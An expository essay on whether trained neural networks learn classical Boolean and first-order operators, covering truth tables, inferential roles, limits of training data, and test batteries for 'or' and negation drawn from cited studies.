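# Whether Learned Logical Operators Could Differ from Classical Ones, and How to Test a Trained Network

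## Classical operators, and four ways a learned one could differ

In logic, an operator is an expression that makes a new statement out of simpler material. Boolean logic covers "and", "or" and "not", which work on whole statements. First-order logic adds "all" and "some", which work on a description and a collection of things that may or may not fit it. All these operators have exact definitions, and digital computers contain circuits that engineers designed to carry out the Boolean ones.

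A neural network runs on such a computer, but its designers usually put no logic into the network itself. It starts as a large set of adjustable numbers, and training changes them until the network's outputs fit a body of data. Trained networks still solve problems that seem to require "or", "not" or "all", so something in them must serve as these operators. Training might have produced the textbook operators, or ones that agree with them in most cases and differ in others.

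Here, a *classical operator* is an operator of Boolean or first-order logic, defined only by its truth conditions. A *learned operator* is whatever a trained network uses where a classical operator would work, provided that no one designed it into the network.

### Truth tables

To make the definitions concrete, suppose there are 27 objects, one for each combination of three colours (including blue), three shapes (including the circle) and three sizes. Let an invented adjective, "wudsy", apply to an object when it is a circle or blue. Psychologists have used rule-learning tasks of this kind since the 1950s, and Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) tested language models on one in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*.

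Nine of the objects are circles, nine are blue, and three are both. The table sorts all 27 by the two features and shows how each operator treats each group.

| Circle | Blue | Number of objects | Circle and blue | Circle or blue (inclusive) | Circle or blue (exclusive) | Not a circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 3 | true | true | false | false |
| true | false | 6 | false | true | true | false |
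| false | true | 6 | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | 12 | false | false | false | true |

Inclusive "or" is true when at least one part is true, so "circle or blue" picks out 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 objects. Exclusive "or" is true when exactly one part is true, so it picks out 12. The two differ only on the three blue circles. Below, "or" is inclusive unless marked otherwise.

Each of the last four columns is a *truth function*, a rule that fixes the truth value of a compound from the truth values of its parts. No table could define "because", since "The lights went out because the fuse blew" can be true or false when both parts are true. For two parts there are four rows, and a truth function puts "true" or "false" in each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 two-place truth functions. Some are of little use, such as the one that is true on every row. Rules with different wording can express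 the same truth function. "Blue, or a circle that is not blue" has the same column as the shorter "circle or blue" and picks out the same 15 objects.

"All" and "some" apply to a collection instead of a pair of statements. "All the objects are blue" is true when every object in the collection is blue, and "some object is blue" is true when at least one is. For a collection of three objects, "all" amounts to two "ands" in a row (this one is blue and that one is blue and the other one is blue) and "some" to two "ors". Unlike a chain of "ands", which has a fixed length, "all" applies unchanged to a collection of any size. Among the 27 objects, "all circles are wudsy" is true, but "all wudsy objects are blue" is false because six of the wudsy circles are other colours.

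### Inferences

One can also define an operator by its *functional role*, the full set of inferences it permits and blocks. For example, "or" permits inferring "it is a circle or blue" from "it is a circle". It also permits inferring "it is blue" from "it is a circle or blue" and "it is not a circle" together. It blocks inferring "it is a circle" from "it is a circle or blue" alone.

The truth table determines an operator's role in inference, because an inference is valid when no row makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. For example, the step from "circle or blue" and "not a circle" to "blue" is valid because both premises are true only on the third row, where the conclusion is also true. That step is still valid with exclusive "or", but the step from "circle" to "circle or blue" is not, because its premise is true and its conclusion false on the first row. Exclusive "or"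 also makes it valid to infer "not blue" from "circle or blue" and "circle", which is invalid with inclusive "or".

We can also recover the truth table from the inferences. The steps from either part to the whole require "or" to be true on the first three rows, where at least one part is true. They leave the fourth row open, because an operator that was true on every row would support the same steps. The step that eliminates one part settles the fourth row. If "circle or blue" were true of an object that is neither, that step would lead from true premises to a false conclusion (taking "not" to be classical). So a network could pass every test of the step from a part to the whole and still have learned an operator other than "or".

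Classical inferences are also *formal*, meaning that they stay valid when their non-logical words are replaced, as long as each is replaced the same way throughout. For example, "circle or blue" and "not a circle" imply "blue". Replacing "it is a circle" with "the tenant has paid" and "it is blue" with "the tenant has moved out" gives another valid inference: the tenant has paid or moved out; the tenant has not paid; so the tenant has moved out. "Rex is a poodle, so Rex is a dog" is a good inference but not a formal one, because it fails when "cat" replaces "poodle".

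In *The Best Game in Town*, Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum defend the hypothesis that minds think in a "language of thought", a system of internal symbols that combine somewhat as words do. On their account, logical operators are formal. The step from A-or-B and not-A to B depends only on logical structure, whatever A and B are, and negation is the same operator no matter what it negates. They also allow that a system may have only some features of such a language, so it can meet the classical standard in part.

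### A designed operator and a trained network

The logic of the earliest neural networks was set by hand. *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treats a nerve cell as a unit that either fires or does not, and that fires when a fixed number of its synapses (its contacts with the cells that act on it) are active at once. The simplest version adds two inputs, each 0 or 1. With a threshold of 2, it fires only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". With a threshold of 1, it fires when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". If one input is 1 for circles and the other is 1 for blue objects, the "or" unit fires for the 15 wudsy objects and the "and" unit fires only for the three blue circles.

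McCulloch and Pitts also had a kind of input that stops a unit from firing, which gave them "this and not that". They had no unit for plain "not", as Semerikov, Teplytskyi and colleagues point out in *Computer Simulation of Neural Networks Using Spreadsheets* (2018). A McCulloch-Pitts net with no active input stays silent, but a unit for "not a circle" has to fire whenever "circle" is false. Adding an input that is always on solves this. A single unit that compares the weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold cannot compute exclusive "or", because each input alone would have to reach the threshold, and both together would then exceed it when the unit should stay silent. Three units can compute it: one for "circle and not blue", one for "blue and not circle", and an "or" that takes the outputs of the other two.

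McCulloch and Pitts described a procedure for "constructing nervous nets to order". A designer produces the operator by choosing the threshold and the connections, and nothing in the net changes afterwards. Trying the four possible inputs is enough to check that a two-input unit computes "or".

Later networks kept the units but were trained rather than designed by hand. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that scales the signal passing along it. Each unit adds up the weighted signals it receives and turns the total into an output, usually a graded number rather than just 0 or 1. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Semerikov and colleagues describe training as a loop of feeding in an example, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights to shrink the difference, and going on to the next example. After training,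 the weights of an ordinary network stay fixed, but its *internal state*, the values its units take on while it processes an input, varies from one input to another. The designer of a threshold unit knows that a 1 on a certain line means "circle", but the values in a trained network are unlabeled, so a researcher has to find out whether any part of the internal state stands for "circle", let alone for "or".

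A large language model is a very big network whose basic training is to predict the next word of a text. Loo and colleagues stress that this method is generic. The Transformer, the layered design these models use, has no explicit bias towards logical reasoning, and next-word prediction provides no specialised signal for it. They contrast such models with networks whose builders supplied the structure in another way, for example through a curriculum designed to teach the combining of parts. The training text contains a huge number of examples of "or", some inclusive, some exclusive and some neither. A language model therefore gets plenty of evidence about how people use "or", but no instruction to learn one particular column of the truth table.

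### The four possibilities

McCulloch and Pitts showed that a network can contain classical operators by building some. Loo and colleagues ask what operators an unconstrained network develops when it learns to solve logical problems, and they list four ways the result could differ from Boolean or first-order logic.

The learned operator might have a *partial role*, supporting only some of the classical operator's inferences. A network could reliably infer "it is a circle or blue" from "it is a circle" but fail to infer "it is blue" from "it is a circle or blue" and "it is not a circle".

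Or a learned operator might match the classical one, but only on a *restricted domain* of inputs. Suppose a network handles "or" correctly when it joins two simple features, but makes mistakes when one of the parts is itself a compound, as in "a circle, or blue and not small". Its "or" then has the full functional role of the classical operator only when both parts are simple.

The conclusions might also depend on content as well as form. Suppose a network is told that the keys are in the car or in the kitchen, and that they are not in the car. It concludes that they are in the kitchen. Told instead that the keys are in the car or on the moon, and that they are not in the car, it does not conclude that they are on the moon, even though the logical form is the same. A change in which conclusions a reasoner accepts, when the subject matter changes and the form does not, is a *content effect*.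 People show content effects too, tending to endorse invalid arguments whose conclusions they already believe. This possibility overlaps with the restricted domain, since subject matter is one way to mark off a range of inputs.

In what Loo and colleagues call the extreme case, the mechanism works by resemblance or co-occurrence rather than by anything like logic. A network might label a new object by copying the label of the most similar object it has already seen. It would correctly label many blue objects and many circles as wudsy, although nothing in the network corresponds to "or".

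A mistake on a logical problem does not by itself show that a network's operator differs in any of these four ways. Psychologists have argued for decades over the same inference from human errors. Some take people's systematic errors to mean that ordinary reasoning does not use formal operators. Others reply that the operators are sound and the errors come from elsewhere, such as limits on what information a person finds or selects, or how the person interprets the task's wording. A network that fails on "or" could likewise have a sound operator but struggle with something else, for instance picking the relevant sentence out of a long text.

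### Why "mere implementation" makes the answer matter

Interest in the question goes back to Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of explaining thought by means of networks. The paper compares two toy machines. One has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P. This works however complicated P and Q are, because the machine responds to the form of the expression, and the expression contains P as a part. The other machine is a network in which activity in a node labelled "A&B" causes activity in a node labelled "A", so it also infers A from A&B. But the "A&B" node has no part that means A, the labels play no role in how the machine runs, and inferring C from C&D would require separate nodes and wiring.

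This contrast leads to a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sets out before disputing the argument behind it. Either a network merely associates unstructured items, and so cannot account for much of thinking, or it processes structured representations, and so only implements the symbolic theory. Fodor and Pylyshyn consider implementation irrelevant to psychology. They draw a comparison with the VAX, a computer of the time, which can correctly be described as a network through which excitation spreads but is still an ordinary symbol-processing machine at the level where it handles representations. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had often tried to put structured representations into networks, so the presence or absence of structure could not be the main point of disagreement. That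 reply corrects the description of connectionism, but it does not remove the charge of mere implementation, which is aimed at the networks that do have structure.

A learned operator challenges the dilemma in a way that a designed one cannot. If a trained network turned out to hold the classical "or", with its whole functional role and for any content, Fodor and Pylyshyn could call it an implementation, although Loo and colleagues would answer that it also offers an account of how the operator is acquired, which the symbolic theory lacks. If the network worked by resemblance alone, the charge of mere association would hold. An operator that had only part of the classical role, worked only in a restricted domain, or depended on content would fit neither description well. It would perform some logical functions without being the operator that the symbolic theory assumes, and would provide a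 new hypothesis about what reasoners, perhaps including people, reason with.

Fodor and Pylyshyn defended the symbolic view by arguing that overt behaviour always has several interacting causes, of which symbol manipulation is only one, so a perfectly classical system in a noisy medium can look graded or erratic from outside. A network's departures from the truth table are therefore weaker evidence of a non-classical operator than they seem. Agreement with the table is not decisive either. McCulloch and Pitts observed that indefinitely many nets realise any given logical expression, and that no sample of behaviour identifies the net that produced it. Asking a language model for its rule does not resolve this. It might label all 27 objects correctly and output the rule "circle or blue", but Loo and colleagues note that the English "or" in the rules they elicited could stand for the Boolean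 operator or for something close to it with a different inferential role or domain.

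## What the training examples can and cannot settle

### Missing rows

Training examples rule out some operators and leave others open. If someone labels a blue square "wudsy", the rule cannot be "circle and blue". If they label a red square "not wudsy", the rule cannot be the truth function that is always true. Neither example helps decide whether "or" is inclusive or exclusive, because the two differ only for blue circles.

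A row of the truth table that never occurs in the training examples could hold either "true" or "false" without contradicting them. If k rows are missing, 2^k truth functions fit the examples. For a compound of two parts, one missing row leaves two of the 16 truth functions, and two missing rows leave four.

With enough random examples, a missing row is unlikely. Three of the 27 objects are blue circles, so a random draw misses them with probability 24/27 = 8/9, and n independent draws all miss them with probability (8/9)^n. That probability is 0.31 for 10 draws and 0.05 for 25, and it falls below 0.01 at 40. This assumes that every object is equally likely to be drawn. If only one example in a thousand were a blue circle, even 1,000 draws would all miss them with probability 0.37.

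A test set from the same source has the same gap. A network that had learned exclusive "or" would label 24 of the 27 objects (89%) correctly, but would score 100% on a test that contained no blue circles.

These counts also assume that the network's answer depends only on whether an object is a circle and whether it is blue. Nothing in ordinary training enforces that. A network that also responds to size, and to the particular shape and colour, has 27 cases to get right instead of four. Ten draws include at most ten different objects, which leaves at least 17 without a label, so at least 2^17 = 131,072 ways of labelling the whole collection fit the examples. If the only blue circle among the examples is small, for instance, the data fit an operator that is classical on a restricted domain, acting as an inclusive "or" for small objects and an exclusive "or" for large ones.

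### Valid inferences and verdicts

If the training data consisted of valid inferences instead of labelled objects, we could work out the truth table for "or" from them, but only by assuming that "not" is classical. Without that assumption, even a complete list of the valid inferences does not determine the truth tables, as Rudolf Carnap pointed out in *Formalization of Logic* (1943).

For example, suppose we count a sentence as true if it is a theorem, meaning that logic alone proves it, and as false otherwise. Let p be "it is a circle". Logic alone proves neither p nor "not p", so both count as false. But it does prove "p or not p", so that sentence is true although both its parts are false, which contradicts the fourth row of the table. Yet no valid inference leads from true premises to a false conclusion, because whatever follows from theorems is itself a theorem. This holds even for the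 step from "A or B" and "not A" to B.

"And" still follows its classical truth table under this valuation, because "A and B" is a theorem exactly when A and B are both theorems. "Not" violates its table, since p and "not p" are both false. "Or" is no longer a truth function. If q is "it is blue", then "p or q" is false and "p or not p" is true, although both parts are false in each case.

A seminar abstract from Stockholm University records that Carnap thought this a major problem for formalizations of logic and suggested two kinds of remedy. Alonzo Church replied that it gave no reason to revise classical logic, and Koslow (2010), in *Carnap's Problem*, sides with Church. Either way, a learner still has to infer the operator from the data, and correct arguments alone do not single out the classical one. If the examples also require rejecting "A or B" whenever A and B are both rejected, Carnap's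 valuation no longer fits. Labelled objects supply these rejections directly, since the 12 objects that are neither circles nor blue are labelled "not wudsy".

Carnap's valuation puts two kinds of sentence under "false": those that logic refutes and those that it leaves undecided. W. V. Quine kept refusal and indecision apart in *The Roots of Reference* (1974), where he considered a learner who can assent to a sentence, dissent from it or abstain. A *verdict function* takes the verdicts on the parts and gives the verdict on the compound. For "and" it looks like this:

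| "A and B" | Assent to B | Abstain on B | Dissent from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assent to A** | assent | abstain | dissent |
| **Abstain on A** | abstain | abstain or dissent | dissent |
| **Dissent from A** | dissent | dissent | dissent |

In the four corners of the table, where the learner assents to or dissents from each part, the verdicts match the classical truth table. In the centre, where it abstains on both parts, those abstentions don't fix the verdict on the whole. If one of the 27 objects is in a closed box, a sensible learner abstains on "it is a circle", "it is blue" and "it is a circle and blue". It also abstains on "it is a square", but it dissents from "it is a circle and a square" because no object is both. Similarly, with "or", a learner that abstains on both parts would abstain on "a circle or blue" but assent to "a circle or not a circle".

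Quine thought that a child could learn this kind of "and" by observing when speakers assent and dissent, and that the two-valued truth function was learned later and was more theoretical. A network trained on the same data could learn any of several operators. In the centre of the table, one might always give abstention, another might always give dissent, and a third might give a verdict that depends on whether A and B can be true together. All three would agree with classical "and" whenever the verdicts on the parts are definite, so examples that never involve uncertainty cannot distinguish them.

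### Text without labels

A language model's basic training uses strings of words, usually with no explicit labels for which are true. In *AND does not mean OR*, Traylor, Feiman and Pavlick (2021) tested how much a small model can learn about logical operators from strings alone. They used an artificial language with 5,000 symbols for simple statements and five interchangeable symbols for each of "and", "or" and "not". If a model learned what the operators mean, its internal vectors for the five "and" symbols should be more similar to one another than to those for the "or" symbols.

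The researchers generated four kinds of training text, each with 100,000 sentences:

- The first kind contained any sentence that the grammar allows.
- The second left out contradictions, so every sentence was true in at least one possible situation.
- The third imitated informative speech. For two chosen situations and two alternatives, it used the shortest sentence true in both of the former and false in both of the latter.
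- The fourth was like the second, but after each sentence came a list of truth values for its simple statements that made the whole sentence true.

The researchers trained two sizes of Transformer and two sizes of LSTM (an older design that reads text one symbol at a time) on each kind of text, five times each. The models had between 192,000 and 545,000 adjustable numbers. To test them, the researchers took one symbol for each operator as an exemplar and assigned each of the remaining 12 symbols to the exemplar with the most similar vector. They repeated this for all 125 choices of exemplars. Guessing would score 33%, while a model that recognised "not" but guessed between "and" and "or" would score about 67%.

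Nearly all the models separated "not" from "and" and "or", probably because "not" takes one statement and the others take two. "And" and "or" were much harder to separate from each other. Of the 16 combinations of model and training text, only the small Transformer trained with explicit truth values separated them perfectly. For every model, the first kind of text gave the poorest separation and the fourth gave the best. Leaving out contradictions helped the Transformers but not the LSTMs, and there was no evidence that informativeness improved separation further.

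When the text only has to be grammatical, "and" and "or" occupy the same positions. If the grammar picks them equally often, swapping them throughout would give an equally likely text, so no learner could tell which was which. Leaving out contradictions breaks this symmetry, since "A and not A" disappears while "A or not A" stays, but the difference appears only in sentences that repeat a statement. Explicit truth values make the difference much easier to see, because "A and B" is always followed by "true" for both parts, while "A or B" can be followed by any of three combinations of truth values. Traylor (2024), in *The Emergence of Symbolic Structure from Data in Prototype Neural Networks*, concludes more generally that performance depends on how separable the operators are by their distribution in the data.

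The negative result covers only the fixed vector that a model stores for each symbol, and Traylor and colleagues acknowledge that later layers might encode the distinction instead. They found some further evidence in the sentences that the models generated. The small Transformer trained on text without contradictions produced grammatical sentences 87.2% of the time, but only 85.4% of its output was both grammatical and free of contradiction, so it had not fully learned the constraint. These were very small models trained on artificial text, and ordinary writing contains many more clues to what is true. The experiment gives good reason to look for such clues in a model's training data, but much weaker reason to think that a large language model has not learned "or".

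Traylor also tested whether object-tracking vision models could reason by exclusion, the visual counterpart of inferring B from "A or B" and "not A". The models did not generalise to this inference when their training data did not explicitly include it.

### How a learner fills the gaps

When the data allow several operators, the outcome depends on which one the learner tends towards. Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, gives an account in which that tendency is explicit and the learner starts without any logical operators. It begins with two symbols, S and K, from combinatory logic, a formalism for writing functions without variables. Each symbol has a single rewriting rule:

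```
K x y    →  x
S x y z  →  (x z) (y z)
```

K keeps the first of two items and drops the second. S passes its third item to each of the other two and combines the results. Neither rule mentions truth, but Piantadosi shows that expressions built only from S and K can behave like the Boolean operators. If "true" is (K K), "false" is K, and "or" is (S S (K (K K))), the rules rewrite "or" as follows:

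```
or A B  =  S S (K (K K)) A B
        →  S A (K K) B
        →  (A B) K
```

If A is false, this becomes K B K, which gives B. If A is true, it becomes (K K B) K, which gives (K K), the expression for "true", whatever B is. The result is inclusive "or". The expression gets its meaning from how it acts on the expressions for "true" and "false", and these get theirs in the same way. Piantadosi takes this idea from conceptual role semantics, the theory that a mental symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols.

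The learner receives facts, for example, that "or" applied to "true" and "false" gives "true", and must assign an expression to every symbol so that all the facts hold. Many assignments usually work. To choose among them, Piantadosi proposes a prior that halves a candidate's probability for each extra symbol and each extra rewriting step, which favors short expressions that finish quickly. His demonstration simplifies this by assuming that the facts contain no errors and choosing the fastest assignment that satisfies them all.

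One of Piantadosi's examples is a dominance hierarchy, as in a group of animals. The facts cover nearly all the relations among a, b, c and d, but not whether a dominates d. Piantadosi notes that this relation "could be anything". The preference for simplicity selects an assignment in which a dominates d and d does not dominate a. Similarly, if the facts about "or" left out the case in which both parts are true, inclusive and exclusive "or" would both fit the facts, and the choice would depend on which had the simpler expression.

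This is a serious answer to the worry that no one could learn Boolean logic without already having it, but it is weaker evidence about trained networks. Piantadosi argues that networks could carry out the S and K rules, but his program finds its expressions by systematically trying candidates, not by adjusting weights. An ordinary network's design and training method bias it toward some solutions over others, and no one writes these biases down in advance.

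Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, take the opposite route and restrict the learner so tightly that they can prove how well it will fill the missing rows. Their method, MACCHIATO, learns a function of B yes/no inputs from T rows of its truth table. It works in rounds:

1. It estimates each input's influence, which is how often changing that input alone changes the answer. For this it needs pairs of training examples that differ in exactly one input.
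2. It keeps a small number of the most influential inputs and ignores the rest. Examples that now look the same vote on the answer.
3. ESPRESSO, a standard program for simplifying circuits, finds a compact formula in "and", "or" and "not" that agrees with those votes. Ties and missing rows count as "don't care", so the program can fill them in whichever way makes the formula simpler.
4. The next round learns a formula for the remaining errors and joins it to the earlier result with exclusive "or", which reverses the answer wherever the new formula is true.

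A second procedure then converts the finished formula into a neural network, with a known group of units for each operator. The guarantee is an upper limit on the fraction of the whole truth table that the network gets wrong:

error ≤ C × √( m × (2^S + S ln(eB/S) + ln(m/δ)) / T )

Here m is the maximum number of rounds, S is the largest number of inputs that matter in any round (not Piantadosi's symbol), δ is part of the allowed probability of failure, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The theorem requires several assumptions:

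- The examples are independent draws in which every row of the truth table is equally likely. An appendix extends the analysis to other distributions.
- The estimates of influence are accurate in every round, except with some small probability.
- A clear margin separates the influence of the inputs that the method should keep from that of the inputs it should drop.
- In each round, the remaining errors depend on no more than S inputs, all of them among those that the method should keep.
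- Each round uses a fresh batch of examples. The practical version reuses the same ones.

The bound is loose at the sizes the experiments used. With 15 inputs, eight of which matter, 1,000 examples, one round, δ = 0.05 and C set to 1, it comes to about 0.52, which is no better than guessing. In practice, with the same numbers of inputs and examples and a limit of 20 rounds, the method reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for a network of the same depth and width trained by the usual gradient method.

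In that experiment the method could keep eight inputs, exactly the number that mattered. It did badly when the examples contained too few pairs that differ in only one input. Random sampling gives about 15 such pairs per input in the successful case, but only about one with 23 inputs and 4,000 examples. In the second case the method's accuracy was 60.7%, lower than the ordinary network's.

Ghoukasian and Kratsios also distinguish the statistical guarantee from what they call the certificate, which establishes that the network computes the learned formula on every possible input. The certificate does not establish that the formula is right about rows missing from the examples, and further training can invalidate the certificate. The conversion procedure supplies a ready-made group of units for each operator, so the operators are designed and only the formula that combines them comes from the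 data.

### What to check in the training data

Before testing a trained network, researchers should count the training examples on each row of the truth table, broken down by anything else the network could respond to, such as size, topic or the number of nested operators. If the examples of "blue or circular" include no blue circles, a network that treats "or" as exclusive is consistent with its data. If they include only small blue circles, the network's behaviour on large ones shows how it generalises, but little about what the examples taught it.

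The kind of feedback matters as well as the coverage. Data with only true sentences or valid arguments provide less information than data that also mark some sentences as false. If some examples have the answer "cannot tell", one should check whether they include both pairs of parts that exclude each other, such as "circle" and "square", and pairs that do not, such as "circle" and "blue".

If two operators take the same number of inputs, a further check is whether the data would have been just as likely with the two swapped throughout. If so, no network of any size could have learned the difference between them from those data. It also helps to search the data for the exact inferences that the test will use, because a network that has seen them many times may have learned them individually.

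Outsiders cannot fully carry out these checks on the training text of a large commercial language model. A researcher can instead teach the model a new word, such as "wudsy", through examples in the prompt, chosen so that every row of the truth table appears. If a row is missing, the model may fill it in based on its original training text, where "or" often means "one or the other but not both".

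## Testing which inferences a learned operator supports

Training data can be consistent with several operators, so a researcher also has to test the trained network. The most direct way is to present inferences containing "or" that distinguish the likely candidates, and record which inferences the network accepts.

### A battery for "or"

The table shows whether each of eight inferences is valid when "or" is inclusive, when it is exclusive, and when it means "and".

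| Item | Premises | Conclusion | Inclusive "or" | Exclusive "or" | "Or" as "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | p | p or q | valid | invalid | invalid |
| Elimination | p or q; not p | q | valid | valid | valid (premises conflict) |
| Cases | p or q; if p then r; if q then r | r | valid | valid | valid |
| Part from whole | p or q | p | invalid | invalid | valid |
| Exclusion | p or q; p | not q | invalid | valid | invalid |
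| Order | p or q | q or p | valid | valid | valid |
| Repetition | p | p or p | valid | invalid | valid |
| Negated whole | not (p or q) | not p | valid | invalid | invalid |

Exclusive "or" fails the repetition item because "a circle or a circle" would be false of a circle. It fails the negated whole because "not (p or q)" would also be true when both parts are true. If "or" means "and", the premises of the elimination item contradict each other, and in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A network might react to the contradiction differently, so its answer to that item is poor evidence about whether its "or" means "and".

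Elimination, cases and order have the same verdict in all three columns, so testing them cannot distinguish these operators. If a network fails one of these tests, that is evidence against all three operators.

For every truth function, some pairs of items are either both valid or both invalid. Elimination and cases are valid exactly when "p or q" is false whenever p and q are both false. Addition and the negated whole are valid exactly when "p or q" is true whenever p is true. If a network reliably passes cases but fails elimination, none of the 16 truth functions can explain the result, as long as the network's "not" and "if" are classical. Either its "or" has a partial role or its "not" is at fault, and tests of "not" without "or" can help decide which.

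Published test sets already contain several of these items. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) tests addition with invented nouns, such as inferring "Alex is earthy or an impus" from "Alex is an impus", and has a similar version of the cases item. Invented words prevent a model from relying on its beliefs about the subject. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) has an example of the part-from-whole item. If every pet is a cat or a dog and Alice is a pet, it follows that Alice is a cat or a dog, but not that she is a cat.

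*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) pairs elimination with the exclusion item, which it treats as a fallacy called "affirming the disjunction". Each has two versions, depending on which side of "or" the second premise is about. The exclusion item is a fallacy only if "or" is inclusive, so a network that takes "or" as exclusive would lose marks for an inference that is valid on that reading.

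Every item should have a second version with p and q exchanged. A network whose "or" copied its first part would accept the step from p to "p or q" but not the step from q to "p or q". If the two versions give different results, there is an order effect, though finding its source inside the network requires other methods.

### Errors and missing inferences

A researcher needs to know the network's ordinary error rate to tell a missing inference from an occasional mistake. The researcher can measure that rate with control items, such as "p and q, so p", that match the battery in length and wording but do not contain "or".

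Suppose the error rate on the controls is 5%. At the same rate, the network would make one error on average in 20 examples of addition. The probability of three or more errors would be 0.08, so three errors would be weak evidence of a difference from the controls. The probability of six or more would be only about 0.0003. Across all eight items, with 20 examples each, the probability that at least one reaches six errors by chance is below 0.003. With a threshold of four errors, it would be 0.12.

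A threshold of six errors out of 20 is also low enough to detect guessing, since a network that guesses would make fewer than six errors with probability 0.02. The threshold works poorly for an inference that the network supports weakly. If the true error rate on addition were 15%, three times the control rate, the network would make six or more errors only 7% of the time. Detecting this difference would take a few hundred examples.

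These probabilities assume that the errors are independent. Twenty copies of one sentence with different names may all fail for the same reason, so the examples should vary in wording as well. Results should also be reported separately for each item. A network that accepts every inference agrees with inclusive "or" on six of the eight items, and an average of 75% would hide its failure to tell valid inferences from invalid ones.

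### Negation and "or" in small networks

*Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema, 2025) tested whether networks can combine operators in ways that were absent from their training data. The input was a formula with up to five variables, built from "not", "and", inclusive "or", exclusive "or" and "if and only if". The network had to output variable values that make the formula true, and any such assignment counted as correct. For "not a, and (b or c)", one correct answer is "a false, b true", which leaves out c because the formula is then true whatever the value of c.

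They compared three architectures for the part of the network that reads the formula:

- a Transformer, in a plain version that numbers the symbols from left to right and in a version that encodes each symbol's place in the formula's structure
- a graph network, which links each symbol to the ones directly above and below it in that structure
- an LSTM

After training on 800,000 formulas, the plain Transformer solved 94% of new formulas of the same kind, the Transformer with structural encodings 91%, the LSTM 90% and the graph network 87%. The task is easier than it sounds, because on average half of all complete assignments make a formula true.

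The dataset that Langedijk and colleagues started from contained formulas whose longer parts were mostly on one side. Networks trained on it lost at least 25% accuracy when the two parts of each formula were swapped, although none of the operators depends on the order of its parts. The researchers rebalanced the formulas before running the main experiment.

They then made seven new training sets, each missing one pattern. To remove "not" applied to "or", for example, they rewrote every "not (A or B)" as the equivalent "not A and not B". The training set still contained "not" and "or" in other combinations, and the correct answers stayed the same. A network with a general "not" and a general "or" should be able to combine them.

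Four of the missing patterns caused the Transformers little or no trouble:

- "not" applied to the variable b
- "and" with a negated left part
- "and" applied to an exclusive "or"
- "if and only if" applied to a negated part

The other three patterns applied "not" to "and", "or" and exclusive "or". The plain Transformer failed on these even when the formulas were very short. Structural encodings, the graph network or the LSTM helped with some negated operators, but performance was still worse than on patterns without a negated operator. When negated "or" was the missing pattern, no architecture could solve even "not (a or b)" as a whole formula. Networks trained on all the patterns scored at least 97.5% on a test set of short formulas, so the gap in the training data caused the failure.

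The task requires assignments instead of inferences, but the answers are still relevant to the battery. The Transformer with structural encodings gave "a true, b false" for "not (a or b)". If it treats that assignment as making the formula true, it does not support the inference from "not (a or b)" to "not a", which is the negated-whole item. Its accuracy on formulas without the missing pattern stayed the same, so "or" still worked elsewhere. Since a classical "or" and a classical "not" would together guarantee the negated-whole inference, the problem seems to be how the model combines the two.

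The published wrong answers suggest more than one cause. For "not (e or c)", the graph network answered "c true" and left e open, which would be correct for "e or c", as if the "not" were missing. The LSTM answered "e false" and left c open. That is wrong for "e or c" but correct for "not (e and c)", a pattern in its training data. The Transformer's "a true, b false" fits both explanations. No answer fits an exclusive "or", because the negated formula would then require both variables to have the same value. These are single examples, but Langedijk and colleagues also checked how often removing the "not" left the output unchanged. This happened most often with the plain Transformer and least often with the graph network and LSTM.

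Langedijk and colleagues conclude that the Transformers did not form one negation that works for every operator and had to learn a separate one for each. A guess is more likely to be right for negated "and" than for negated "or", because "not (a and b)" is true in three of four situations and "not (a or b)" in only one, but this difference cannot explain why the fully trained networks did well on both. The networks had fewer than two million parameters and were trained only on formulas, so the result does not carry over directly to large language models. Repeating the experiment on a large model would mean retraining it for each missing pattern, which they consider too expensive.

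### A classifier with adjustable operators

An earlier project tried to make the operators visible in the network's own parameters. Ng, Fan and Chan (2019), in *A Universal Logic Operator for Interpretable Deep Convolution Networks*, built image classifiers that combine two numbers x and y with the formula

U(x, y) = αxy + βy + γx + b

and let training set α, β, γ and b along with the ordinary weights. With 0 for "false" and 1 for "true", particular settings give familiar operators:

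| Operator | α | β | γ | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| inclusive "or" | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| exclusive "or" | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For example, exclusive "or" on two true inputs gives −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. With four free parameters and four rows, the formula can produce any of the 16 truth functions.

After training on standard small-image datasets, many of the operators did not exactly match any named one. Most were close to "and", for instance with α = 1.03, β = −0.03 and γ = 0.03, but a small portion were far from every named operator. One of these had α = 2.40, β = 0.18 and γ = 2.52. Ignoring b, it gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.18 when only y is 1, 2.52 when only x is 1, and 5.10 when both are 1. This operator is not a truth function; it responds mainly to x, and more strongly when y is also present. The classifiers with adjustable operators were only slightly more accurate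 than those with a fixed "and".

This was an early demonstration that training does not have to settle on a textbook operator, but the result was not a learned "or" in the sense used here. The designers supplied a formula with a place for an operator. Its inputs, x and y, were a signal and a connection weight rather than two statements, and neither had to be 0 or 1. Ng and colleagues did not test any inferences. They describe the unusual operators as mixtures of the named ones, but every possible setting of α, β and γ gives such a mixture, so we cannot tell from this description what the unusual operators do.

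### What a word means and how a reader takes it

When a network works with ordinary language, an unexpected answer may come from how it interprets the sentence rather than from its logical operator. If someone says that Jane ate cake or ice cream, most people conclude that she did not have both, since a speaker who knew she had both would have said "and". Similarly, "some students passed" suggests that not all of them did. Linguists call such a suggestion an *implicature*. The sentence can still be true when its implicature is false, so someone whose "or" is inclusive will often behave as if it were exclusive.

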